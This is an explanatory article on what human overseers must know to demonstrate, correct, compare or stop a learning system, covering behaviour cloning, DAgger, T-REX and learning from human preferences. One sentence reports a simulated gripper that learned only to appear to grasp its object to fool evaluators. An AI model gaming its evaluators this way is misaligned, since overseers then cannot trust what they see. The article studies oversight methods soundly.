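# What human overseers must know to give useful feedback: demonstrating good behaviour versus recognising failure

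## What kinds of feedback can an overseer give, and what does each require?

Human feedback is one of the main ways of training a learning system, whether the system moves a robot arm or answers questions. The person who watches the system and gives it feedback is its overseer. An overseer's position is similar to that of a driving instructor, who can take the wheel and show a learner how to join a motorway, or sit in the passenger seat and brake when the learner pulls out in front of a lorry. To demonstrate the manoeuvre, the instructor has to know what a good driver does at every moment of it, but to brake she only has to know that the gap is too small.

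An overseer may therefore know which action is best, or may be sure only that a particular action is bad, as passengers often are. This difference matters most when people want a system to do work they could not do themselves. Scalable oversight addresses this situation with methods meant to keep human feedback reliable as systems take on work that people find hard to judge.

### A robot on a grid

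Most algorithms for learning from an overseer come from reinforcement learning, in which a system uses a numerical score to learn which actions to take. The following example illustrates its vocabulary. A delivery robot on a four-by-four grid must carry a parcel from A1 to its goal, D1. There are open pits at C1 and C2. At each step the robot moves one cell up, down, left or right. Every move succeeds, except that a move against the outer wall leaves the robot where it is. A run ends when the robot reaches the goal or falls into a pit. The arrows mark the best move in each cell, or the two best where they tie.

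| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start: → or ↓ | ↓ | pit | goal |
| 2 | → or ↓ | ↓ | pit | ↑ |
| 3 | → | → | → | ↑ |
| 4 | ↑ or → | ↑ or → | ↑ or → | ↑ |

Six terms describe the robot's problem.

- A state, $s$, is the situation the learner is in. For the robot it is the cell on which it stands.
- An action, $a$, is something the learner can do in a state, here one of the four moves.
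- The reward, $r(s,a)$, is the score for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar grid with lava in place of pits, and their numbers will do: +1 for reaching the goal, −200 for falling in, 0 for anything else.
- A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take it.
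- The discount factor, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value.
- The Q-value is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. It is the reward for this step plus the discounted Q-value of the next one, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q^{\pi}(s',a')]$, where $s'$ is the state the learner lands in and $a'$ is the action the policy picks there. Once a run has ended there is nothing more to add.

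When the robot is at B1, with a discount factor of 0.9 and perfect play after the first move, going down starts a six-move route to the +1. That reward is discounted five times, so the Q-value of going down is $0.9^5$, about 0.59. Going up wastes one move against the wall, which lowers the Q-value to 0.53. Going left wastes two moves and lowers it to 0.48. Going right has a Q-value of −200. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q-value in every state, and a near-optimal policy achieves almost as much reward as an optimal one.

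*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) starts from the observation that reward functions which always lead to the desired behaviour are hard to write, and that what people do around a robot is evidence of the reward they have in mind. It treats every piece of feedback as the overseer's choice from a set of options. Each option corresponds to a trajectory (a stretch of behaviour, written $\xi$), and the learner infers that the chosen trajectory has at least as much reward as those the overseer passed over. Because people make mistakes, the usual version assumes only that the probability of picking an option rises exponentially with its reward, $P(c)\propto e^{\beta r(c)}$, where a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable overseer. What a kind of feedback requires of the overseer then depends largely on the size of the set they must choose well from.

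### Demonstration, correction, comparison, stop

In a demonstration, the overseer does the task and the learner is meant to copy the record. The learner concludes that the demonstrated trajectory $\xi_D$ is at least as good as any other trajectory $\xi$ the overseer could have produced, or $r(\xi_D)\ge r(\xi)$. The overseer must therefore know the best course of action and be able to carry it out. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) assumes in its definition that a demonstration is optimal by the person's own internal reward. Demonstrations almost always cover something like a whole episode, while a correction covers a few steps, according to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). On the grid, a demonstration is all seven moves from A1 round the pits to D1, and it gives the learner an action to copy in every cell along the way. Goecks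 (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, calls this the maximal burden on the human and notes that the method cannot work when the human is unable to do the task at all.

A correction requires less knowledge. While the learner is acting, the overseer intervenes (stops or overrides it), and the correction is the action the overseer takes in its place. If the robot at B1 is about to go right, the overseer sends it down instead. This takes two pieces of knowledge, which *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) separates in its model of the teacher. The teacher first tests whether the learner's action is suboptimal and, only if it is, gives some feedback on how to change it. That feedback may be only a direction. For example, a person can push a robot arm to the left without knowing how far it should go. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*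 (2021) points out that this is useful in practice because even experts can find it hard to supply the optimal action.

How much an overseer must know to give a correction depends on how the algorithm interprets it. Jeon and colleagues describe one interpretation in which the person's push is the best one available at that moment, and another in which the push merely makes the path better than it was. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that some algorithms go further than either and treat the corrected behaviour as a demonstration. Such an algorithm will learn a rough improvement as the right thing to do, even if the overseer did not mean it that way.

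In a comparison, the overseer looks at two trajectories and picks the better one, which gives the learner a single inequality, $r(\xi_1)\ge r(\xi_2)$. The overseer need not be able to produce either trajectory, and both may be poor. The learner can draw conclusions only from the differences between the two. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room that has a rug in it. One path to the goal goes over the rug and another goes around it, and the person picks the path around. The robot can rule out rewards on which walking over the rug is good, but it has learned nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug would have ruled out more rewards, because the person could also have stopped short of the goal and did not.

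With a stop signal, the overseer judges that what the learner is doing is unacceptable, without stating what would be best. Jeon and colleagues concede that this looks like a very sparse signal. They interpret it as a choice between two options, switching the robot off or doing nothing. Switching it off amounts to preferring a trajectory in which the robot stands still from that moment to the one it was about to complete. So the overseer only has to know that carrying on would be worse than standing still. The learner does not find out which of its planned moves was the trouble, or what it should have done instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that someone who improves behaviour afterwards can compare it with the whole original trajectory, while after an intervention one can only estimate how that trajectory would have ended.

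Doing nothing also counts as a choice on this account. If the overseer lets the robot run, the learner has reason to infer that running was no worse than stopping. An overseer who falls asleep therefore gives the learner misleading feedback.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured, on a small grid, how much of the space of possible rewards remained after a simulated teacher had given five pieces of feedback of a single kind. Demonstrations left the least and stop signals the most, because one demonstration implies many inequalities and one stop signal implies only one. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed the possibilities most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stop signals. Comparisons can rank any trajectory against any other, including bad ones, whereas a demonstration only ranks the best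 above the rest. A stop signal compares a trajectory with a shortened version of itself, so it gives information only about that path.

Stop signals did better in another of their experiments, on grids with lava. When the feedback came from situations drawn at random, the robot learned a better reward from stop signals than from comparisons. The stops clustered just before the robot entered the lava, where most of the reward was at stake, while two trajectories picked at random rarely differed in whether they touched the lava. But the simulated teacher in all these experiments knows the true reward and never makes mistakes, so the results show how much information the feedback carries, not how much a person must know to give it.

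### Acting and judging

An overseer's ability to do a task can differ greatly from their ability to judge how a learner does it. The first is the policy the overseer would follow if handed the controls, and the second is the standard they judge the learner by, usually called the reference policy. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for training robots on the moments when a person steps in, gives the two policies separate symbols and allows the reference policy to be much better. Its example is a safety driver in an autonomous car who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The driver is right that something has gone wrong, but slamming on the brakes is a poor thing to teach the car, which should have avoided the situation several seconds earlier.

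There is some evidence that the behaviour ordinary people demonstrate differs from the behaviour they prefer. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, recorded how 15 students drove in a simulator. In a later session, the students rode as passengers while the simulated car drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. They were not told which style was their own. They tended to prefer a significantly more defensive style than their own. They also believed that the style they preferred was their own, but the style they thought was theirs had little correlation with their actual style.

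A car that copied these drivers would therefore have driven in a way they disliked, while a car that learned from their ratings might have done better. The experiment shows that what people do when left to themselves can differ from what they approve of, and that they may not notice the difference. Basu and colleagues also suggest that people may be unable to demonstrate the driving they want, but the experiment did not test whether the students could drive defensively when asked. The sample was small, and the difference between being a passenger and driving may explain part of the gap.

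### The navigator and the lookout

The delivery robot now has two overseers, a navigator who must name a best move in every cell and a lookout who only needs to recognise a move into a pit. Excluding the goal and the pits, the robot has to choose a move in 13 cells. Each cell has four possible moves, so there are 52 combinations of cell and move.

The navigator must know:

- where the goal is, and that the robot is supposed to reach it;
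- where both pits are;
- where each move leads;
- how long the routes round the pits are from each of the 13 cells, so as to tell the shortest from the rest.

The lookout must know:

- what a pit looks like, or where the two pits are;
- where the move that the robot is about to make leads.

The lookout has to object to only four of the 52 combinations: right from B1, right from B2, up from C3 and left from D2. In B1 the navigator has to distinguish a Q-value of 0.59 from one of 0.53, while the lookout has to distinguish −200 from everything else. Abel and colleagues observe that people who help a learner usually pass on knowledge of Q-values, optimal actions, or the true reward for a particular action. The navigator needs to know which actions are optimal everywhere, while the lookout needs to know only the reward for a few particular actions.

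The navigator must also know the whole floor at once, which the lookout does not need to do. Suppose someone fills in the pit at C1. This opens a short route along the top row, so the best move at B1 changes from down to right. The best move at B2 changes from down to up, although B2 does not touch the filled pit. The navigator has to work out the routes again. The lookout stops objecting to the move from B1 into C1, starts objecting to the move from C1 down into C2, and changes no other verdict.

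The lookout's job is therefore far easier to fill. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of methods in which people teach robots while the robots work, likewise says that a person who evaluates needs no expertise in the task, only the ability to judge performance. The survey adds that evaluation gives the learner only limited guidance towards the best policy, so the learner has to explore more. On the original floor, the lookout objects to four moves and lets 48 pass without comment, including the one that delivers the parcel. Can a robot learn its job from this feedback?

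## Why does teaching by demonstration need a near-optimal expert?

Learning from the navigator looks easier than learning from the lookout, because she shows the robot what to do and it only has to copy her. The simplest way of copying is behaviour cloning. An expert, who may be a person or a program, performs the task several times, and a record lists every state $s_i$ the expert passed through and the action $a_i$ the expert took there. The learner treats these pairs as exercises with answers. It looks for the policy that disagrees with the expert in as few of the $N$ recorded states as possible:

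$$\hat{\pi}=\arg\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\pi(s_i)\neq a_i]$$

Suppose the navigator demonstrates the route A1, B1, B2, B3, C3, D3, D2, D1. The robot has a demonstrated move for seven of its 13 cells and has to guess in the other six. If it slips from B3 down to B4, it is in a cell the navigator never visited, and a wrong guess there can take it further off the route. Her demonstration doesn't show how to get back, because she never left the route.

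### How small errors add up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how much damage such slips can do. They consider a task of $T$ steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and a learner that picks a different action from the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states the expert visits. If the steps were independent, as when a program reads digits from unrelated images, the learner would make $T\varepsilon$ mistakes on average. In a task like driving, however, each action affects the next state, so one slip may take the learner to a state the expert never visited. Its low error rate on the expert's states guarantees nothing there, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong.

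The worst case is easy to add up. The chance that the first slip comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$, the error rate at that step, and a slip there spoils at most the $T-t+1$ steps that remain. So

$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon .$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps where a mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps that one mistake can spoil. The table shows the result for an error rate of 1 percent per step.

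| Steps in the task | Mistakes if the steps were unrelated | Steps lost if the learner never recovers | Upper bound, $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 200 | 2 | 114 | 400 |

Going from 10 steps to 20 almost quadruples the loss, while going from 100 to 200 only triples it, because by then most runs have gone wrong and a run cannot lose more steps than it has. A learner that is right 99 percent of the time gets through 100 steps without a slip in only 37 percent of runs. Ross and colleagues also cite a milder example by Kääriäinen, in which a second slip can undo the first, but their formula for it still gives about 29 mistakes over 100 steps.

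The same thing happened in their video game experiments. In a kart race on a track floating in space, a program learned to steer from a human driver's laps. It kept falling off, and more laps did not help because they were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The learner often ended up pressed against one and stayed there because no demonstration included getting unstuck.

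### DAgger

Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm that collects the missing examples. Its name is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, and it works as follows.

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner clones the demonstrations to get a first policy.
2. The learner runs this policy and records the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action the expert would have taken there.
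4. The learner adds the new pairs to all the old ones and retrains on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a number of rounds, and the policy that does best in a final check is the result.

In the early rounds, the expert and the learner can share control, with a weighted coin toss at each step determining whose action the system carries out. This keeps an unskilled learner from filling the training data with states it will never see again once it improves. In the kart race, each round added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track.

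Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the learned policies satisfies

$$J(\hat{\pi})\;\le\;J(\pi_E)+u\,T\,\varepsilon_N+O(1),$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $O(1)$ is an amount that does not grow with the length of the task. The error rate $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest that any single policy open to the learner could achieve on all the states from the $N$ rounds. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With an error rate of 1 percent, 100 steps and $u=2$, the extra cost is 2 plus the constant, where the learner that never recovers loses 37.

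Several conditions have to hold for the cost to grow only in proportion to length:

- The expert must be able to repair the learner's mistakes cheaply. On the grid, most wrong moves waste only a step or two, but nobody can repair a fall into a pit. If one slip can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.
- The learner must be able to match the expert's labels in all the states it has blundered into, as well as on the expert's own route. Otherwise $\varepsilon_N$ is large.
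- There must be enough rounds. The number grows roughly with $uT$ if each round supplies unlimited data, and with $u^2T^2$ in the version they prove for a few runs per round.
- The training loss must be strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), or the learning algorithm must come with an equivalent guarantee. Simple linear models can meet this condition, but deep neural networks generally do not.

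### Labelling states the expert would never have entered

DAgger requires the expert to know more than demonstrating does. To demonstrate, the navigator needs to know the best move only in the seven cells of a route she has chosen herself, but when she labels the cells the robot wanders into, she may need to know it for any of the 13. The difference is small on a grid, but in a real task a bad learner gets into situations that a competent person avoids, so the expert has little practice at getting out of them. The Mario expert didn't have this problem because it was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate exactly what each button would do.

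People find this kind of labelling hard. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, asked ten people to teach a robot arm to separate one object from a cluster on a table. Each person taught it both by steering the arm through the task and by labelling the robot's own attempts afterwards, as in DAgger. With 60 trajectories, the robot succeeded 60 percent of the time after demonstrations and 40 percent after labelling. People who label afterwards have to imagine what their suggested actions would have done, and their labels were highly inconsistent. States the robot reaches by mistake also tend to need more complicated manoeuvres, which are harder to learn even from correct labels.

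The pilot study was small, with ten participants, but Laskey and colleagues report that the difference was statistically significant. They also compared the two methods on 100 simulated grids, where the supervisor was a program that always chose the best move. DAgger did better when the learner was too simple to represent the supervisor's policy, and the two methods did equally well when the learner was more flexible. In the pilot study, where people had to supply the labels, DAgger did worse.

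### HG-DAgger

Driving adds a further difficulty, because someone who turns a steering wheel that may or may not be connected to the car cannot feel the effect of their own actions. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that DAgger puts human experts in this position, and that people who sense a delay or a loss of control tend to overcorrect. In their algorithm, human-gated DAgger, the learner drives until the expert judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The expert then takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control. The algorithm records the expert's actions only during these recoveries, adds them to the earlier demonstrations and retrains the learner on the combined data.

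In HG-DAgger, the expert driver must recognise danger quickly enough to take over at the right moment. Kelly and colleagues say the method is unsuitable where people cannot do this. The driver must also be good at getting out of danger, because the learner copies the recovery.

The learner uses only the navigator's half of this knowledge to choose its actions. It trains on pairs of an observation and the expert's action, exactly as in behaviour cloning. The judgement that the car was in danger starts the recording, but the driving policy does not train on it. A car corrected by a safety driver who slams on the brakes at the last moment would learn only to slam on the brakes. The method therefore depends on good corrections, and Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found in *Q-OIL* that real people's corrections were worse than human demonstrations.

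Kelly and colleagues do use the driver's judgement to estimate which states are dangerous. Their learner is a group of neural networks, and they measure its uncertainty by how much the networks disagree. They then set a danger threshold based on the uncertainty at the moments when the driver took over. In simulation, the trained car collided about 12 times as often when it started in states above the threshold as when it started in states below it. The driver's decisions to step in therefore contained useful information about danger, but the driving policy never received it.

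In a road test using a real car and simulated obstacles, the policy trained with HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, while behaviour cloning's had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that they had too little road data to draw firm conclusions.

### When length does not matter

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was a standard reason to ask experts to label or correct the learner's own behaviour. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that plain cloning can do much better with a different measure of error. The learner minimises the logarithmic loss, $\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}$, instead of the number of disagreements with the expert. This loss is large when the learner gave the expert's action a low probability, and language models train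 on the same loss to predict text. Added up over a run, the loss measures how well the learner predicts the expert's whole trajectory.

If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the expert's policy is among those the learner can represent, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat{\pi})\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $J$ is expected total reward instead of cost, $R$ is the highest total reward a run can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear in the formula because the proof uses the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the run. If this chance is 5 percent, the learner loses at most 5 percent of $R$, whether the run has 100 steps or 1,000.

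This is consistent with the table above, which holds the error rate per step at 1 percent, whereas Foster and colleagues hold the number of demonstrations fixed. A longer demonstration contains more examples, and a learner that uses the same policy at every step can learn from all of them, so its error rate per step can fall as the task gets longer.

Task length matters again when these conditions fail. If every step can earn a reward, the total reward $R$ grows with the task length $T$, and the loss grows in proportion to $T$. If the expert acts partly at random as well, the number of demonstrations may have to grow with the square of $T$. If the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, the loss from its errors can also grow in proportion to $T$, even when the total reward is fixed.

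The experts in these experiments were neural networks, and the learners had the same design, so they could represent the expert's policy. The learner did no worse on longer runs in a simulated walking task or an Atari shooting game. In a task of closing brackets in the right order, it did worse on longer strings, which needed a more complex expert. Human experts are likely to break the conditions more often, because they do not always act the same way in the same situation and, as Kelly and colleagues note, a driver has information that the learner lacks.

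Tasks with continuous actions, such as setting a steering angle, are another exception. A learner choosing among four moves can match the expert exactly, but a learner setting an angle will always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some systems this error grows exponentially with the length of the task for any learner with a smooth, deterministic policy. This can happen even if the system damps small disturbances by itself. The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart by looking at the demonstrations. The two must be controlled differently, and a policy that imitates the expert well will destabilise one of them.

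Simchowitz and colleagues found in simulation that learners can avoid the problem by committing to several actions at a time or by generating actions with a more elaborate random process. Simple cloning also works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states. The theorem covers worst cases, and the walking task of Foster and colleagues had continuous actions but showed no such growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) nevertheless treats the theorem as a reason to change how robots learn, and proposes that they commit to sequences of actions and learn from demonstrations that explore more widely.

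### The expert's ceiling

All these guarantees compare the learner with the expert, and none of them require the expert to be any good. Foster and colleagues stress that their expert can follow any policy. If $\pi_{\text{best}}$ is the best possible policy, the learner's total shortfall in reward is

$$J(\pi_{\text{best}})-J(\hat{\pi})=\underbrace{J(\pi_{\text{best}})-J(\pi_E)}_{\text{expert's shortfall}}+\underbrace{J(\pi_E)-J(\hat{\pi})}_{\text{copying error}} .$$

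More demonstrations, a better loss and DAgger's extra labels all reduce the copying error. They leave the expert's shortfall as it was.

Suppose the navigator is overcautious and always sends the robot along the bottom row, which takes nine moves. With the discount factor of 0.9, the delivery is worth $0.9^8$, or 0.43, while the seven-move route is worth 0.53. A robot that copies her perfectly will earn 0.43 however many deliveries she shows it. For the learner to become near-optimal by copying, the expert must therefore be near-optimal too.

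An expert's mistakes limit the learner a little less when they are random. In one of Laskey and colleagues' grid simulations, the learner received randomly drawn labels 30 percent of the time. With enough data, it averaged them out and performed as well as the supervisor would have without the noise. But a habit such as the navigator's detour doesn't average out, because it appears in every demonstration. The equipment can also cause such habits. Luo and colleagues point out that a person using remote control often has less dexterity than a well-tuned automatic controller.

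### Learning from poor demonstrators

Near-optimal experts are hard to find. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that perfect demonstrations are rarely available and that many applications treat imperfect ones as optimal. Much recent work tries instead to separate the good behaviour in the data from the bad. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) does this within individual robot demonstrations, using retries to learn which stretches of behaviour are valuable and giving mistakes less weight when the robot learns to imitate them. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) estimates the skill of each demonstrator in data from many, such as drivers of different ability. Such methods still need some good behaviour to learn from, and the paper acknowledges that there is hardly any reliable signal if all the demonstrators have very low expertise.

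Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, found a way to learn from demonstrations that are all poor, provided that someone ranks them. Their method, T-REX, belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward function from behaviour. Earlier methods of this kind looked for a reward that made the demonstrations seem near-optimal, so they inherited the demonstrator's faults. T-REX looks for a reward $\hat{r}$ that explains why one demonstration is better than another. It trains $\hat{r}$ so that, for a worse trajectory $\xi_i$ and a better one $\xi_j$, the probability

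$$P(\xi_j \text{ better than } \xi_i)=\frac{\exp\sum_{s\in\xi_j}\hat{r}(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in\xi_i}\hat{r}(s)+\exp\sum_{s\in\xi_j}\hat{r}(s)}$$

comes out high. The learner then practises on its own to earn as much of this reward as it can. From a delivery in eleven moves that ranks below one in nine, a robot could infer that shorter is better, and then discover the seven-move route that nobody showed it.

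Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained programs. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games, while a version of behaviour cloning did worse than the average demonstration in all eight. In Breakout, T-REX scored 221 and the best demonstration scored 32. But in Hero it scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. The learned reward did not predict which behaviour would score well beyond the range of the demonstrations. With demonstrations from human novices, T-REX clearly beat the best player in three of five games.

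The rankings in these tests came from the true scores, so they contained no mistakes. Brown and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to watch pairs of videos of the programs' games and pick the better performance. The resulting rankings were right for 63 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. The workers did not have to play the games and had only a short description of each game's goal.

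## What can people teach by judging behaviour they could not produce?

The crowdworkers who ranked Atari videos for T-REX did not have to play, but the method still needed someone or something to supply the performances. Two years earlier, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had shown how to train a learner without demonstrations. The learner produces all the behaviour itself, starting with random movements, and people only say which of two attempts is better. One stated aim was to teach tasks in which people can recognise the behaviour they want but not necessarily demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body.

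### Two clips and a reward model

Three processes run side by side.

1. The learner acts in its environment and practises to earn as much predicted reward as it can.
2. A program takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the learner's behaviour and shows them to the overseer. She picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers that she can't tell.
3. A neural network called the reward model adjusts its estimate of the reward for each step so that it predicts her choices.

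The reward model scores every moment of the learner's practice, including those nobody watches, so a small amount of human feedback is enough to train the learner. In these experiments people judged less than 1 percent of what the learner did.

To turn rewards into predicted choices, Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It is the formula that T-REX later applied to ranked demonstrations. With $\hat{R}(\xi)$ for the total reward that the model assigns to clip $\xi$, it simplifies to

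$$P(\xi_1 \text{ better than } \xi_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat{R}(\xi_1)-\hat{R}(\xi_2))}} .$$

Suppose the reward model gives a total of 1.2 to a clip of the delivery robot moving down from B1, and −0.3 to a clip of it bumping against the wall. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that the overseer prefers the first clip is $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or about 0.82. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

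Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the overseer's choice. The loss is 0.20 if she picks the first clip and 1.70 if she picks the second, in which case training shifts the model's estimates much further.

People also sometimes press the wrong key, even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10 percent of choices are random. This assumption lowers the 0.82 prediction to 0.79 and caps every prediction at 0.95, so a single mistake distorts the reward model less.

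### The backflip

The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. No score for backflips existed, so an overseer repeatedly compared two clips of the robot moving and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could flip backwards, land upright and repeat the movement. To demonstrate the flip, the overseer would have had to set the forces at the robot's joints many times a second.

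The backflip was harder to specify in a reward function than to judge. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that its researchers spent two hours writing such a function, with terms for rotation, height and other features. Hopper learned to flip from it, but much less elegantly than from human comparisons. Christiano and colleagues also used comparisons to teach another simulated robot to move forward on one leg, and a car in the racing game Enduro to stay level with the other cars instead of overtaking them.

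The researchers measured the method's performance more exactly on tasks that have a score, which they hid from the learner. On eight simulated robot tasks, most of them about walking, swimming or balancing, 700 human comparisons were enough for the learner to nearly match one that received the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the results were mixed. In most games, the learner did about as well with human comparisons as with error-free ones computed from the score, or slightly worse. In Qbert, the learner trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

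In Enduro, a learner trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the game's own score. A learner that explores at random rarely passes a car, so the score gives it little to learn from, whereas the human judges favoured any progress towards passing one. The human results come from a single run per task, so differences between individual games are weak evidence.

### What a comparison presupposes

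To compare two outcomes, an overseer must be able to rank them, but she does not have to know the best action. For Hopper's ordinary task, the contractors who gave feedback were told to prefer the robot whose centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by its height. The instructions did not mention the joints. On the delivery grid, an overseer can prefer a clip in which the parcel arrives to one in which the robot circles in the bottom row, even if she does not know the shortest route.

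The overseer does not need a threshold for failure either, and the learner does not receive one. The formula uses only the difference between the two clips' total rewards. If the clips are equally long, adding the same amount to the reward for every step raises both totals equally and leaves the prediction unchanged. If the robot falls into the pit at C1 in one clip and the pit at C2 in the other, the overseer calls a tie, as she would for two equally quick deliveries. White, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a person who sees two poor attempts can prefer one but cannot say that both are bad.

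Comparing two moves demands more of a person, in one respect, than watching for unsafe ones. A lookout can let two safe moves pass, but someone comparing them has to decide which is better or admit that she can't tell. She also has to be able to see the difference. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large forces from their robot tasks because a person watching a video cannot see forces. OpenAI warns that learning from comparisons works only as well as the evaluator's sense of what correct behaviour looks like, and gives the example of a simulated gripper that only seemed to grasp its object.

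People's ranking of behaviour also has to cover what the learner is doing now. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the learner in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had been trained only on comparisons of early behaviour and captured only part of the goal. People therefore have to keep making comparisons as the learner improves, and the behaviour they judge becomes better and less familiar than it was at the start.

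### Demonstrating and comparing on a real robot arm

Experiments with simulated robots don't show whether people find comparing easier than demonstrating. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) explain that demonstrating on a robot arm is hard because the controls are often imprecise, and many have fewer directions of movement than the arm itself. Comparisons avoid this problem, but each answer provides at most one bit of information. Their method therefore uses a demonstration to get a rough idea of what the person wants, then refines that idea with comparisons.

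In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) tested this combination of demonstrations and comparisons with 15 people, six of whom had experience in robotics. The participants taught a robot arm, which they steered with a keyboard, to reach a target while keeping low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person taught the arm once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues chose these numbers so that a simulated teacher would do about equally well with either method. The participants then watched the arm perform in a changed setting.

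Many participants had trouble steering the arm, and several said so in their comments. They judged that the arm did the task significantly better after the combined training, and significantly more of them would choose that method again. After demonstrations alone, the arm often did not even reach for the target. The learner had learned from the demonstrations to prioritise avoiding the obstacle above all, and in one test the obstacle was closer than before.

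But the participants did not rate the combined method as significantly easier to use ($p=0.297$). One reason may be that the program took about 45 seconds to prepare each pair of movements. One person also found it hard to tell what the comparisons were meant to test. In a further study, Bıyık and colleagues chose the pairs by a rule that accounts for how sure a person is likely to be of the answer, and participants found these questions significantly easier. Their example of a hard question is whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, which splits the possibilities in half but which nobody can answer.

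The study supports adding comparisons to demonstrations, but it did not test comparisons alone. Those were tested in simulation, where learning was slow. A simulated arm learned as much from one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons as it did from 20 comparisons alone, and in a driving task it took 30 comparisons alone to match the same combination. For the arm, three demonstrations were worse than one, because good demonstrations of that task are hard to give and the poor ones misled the learner. Even a person who steers badly can therefore teach something by demonstration, if her judgements can correct it afterwards.

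### Do non-experts suffice?

DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, an account of the 2017 experiments, claims that people with no technical experience can teach a complex goal. Its example is a backflip taught with half an hour of feedback from a non-expert. But according to the paper on the experiments, its authors gave the feedback for the backflip and the other new behaviours. Contractors gave feedback on the tasks with known scores, and an author stood in for them on two of the robot tasks.

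The contractors also knew more than the word "non-expert" suggests. They could not have programmed the learner or matched its best play, but they received written rules for what counts as better in each task, and they had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it.

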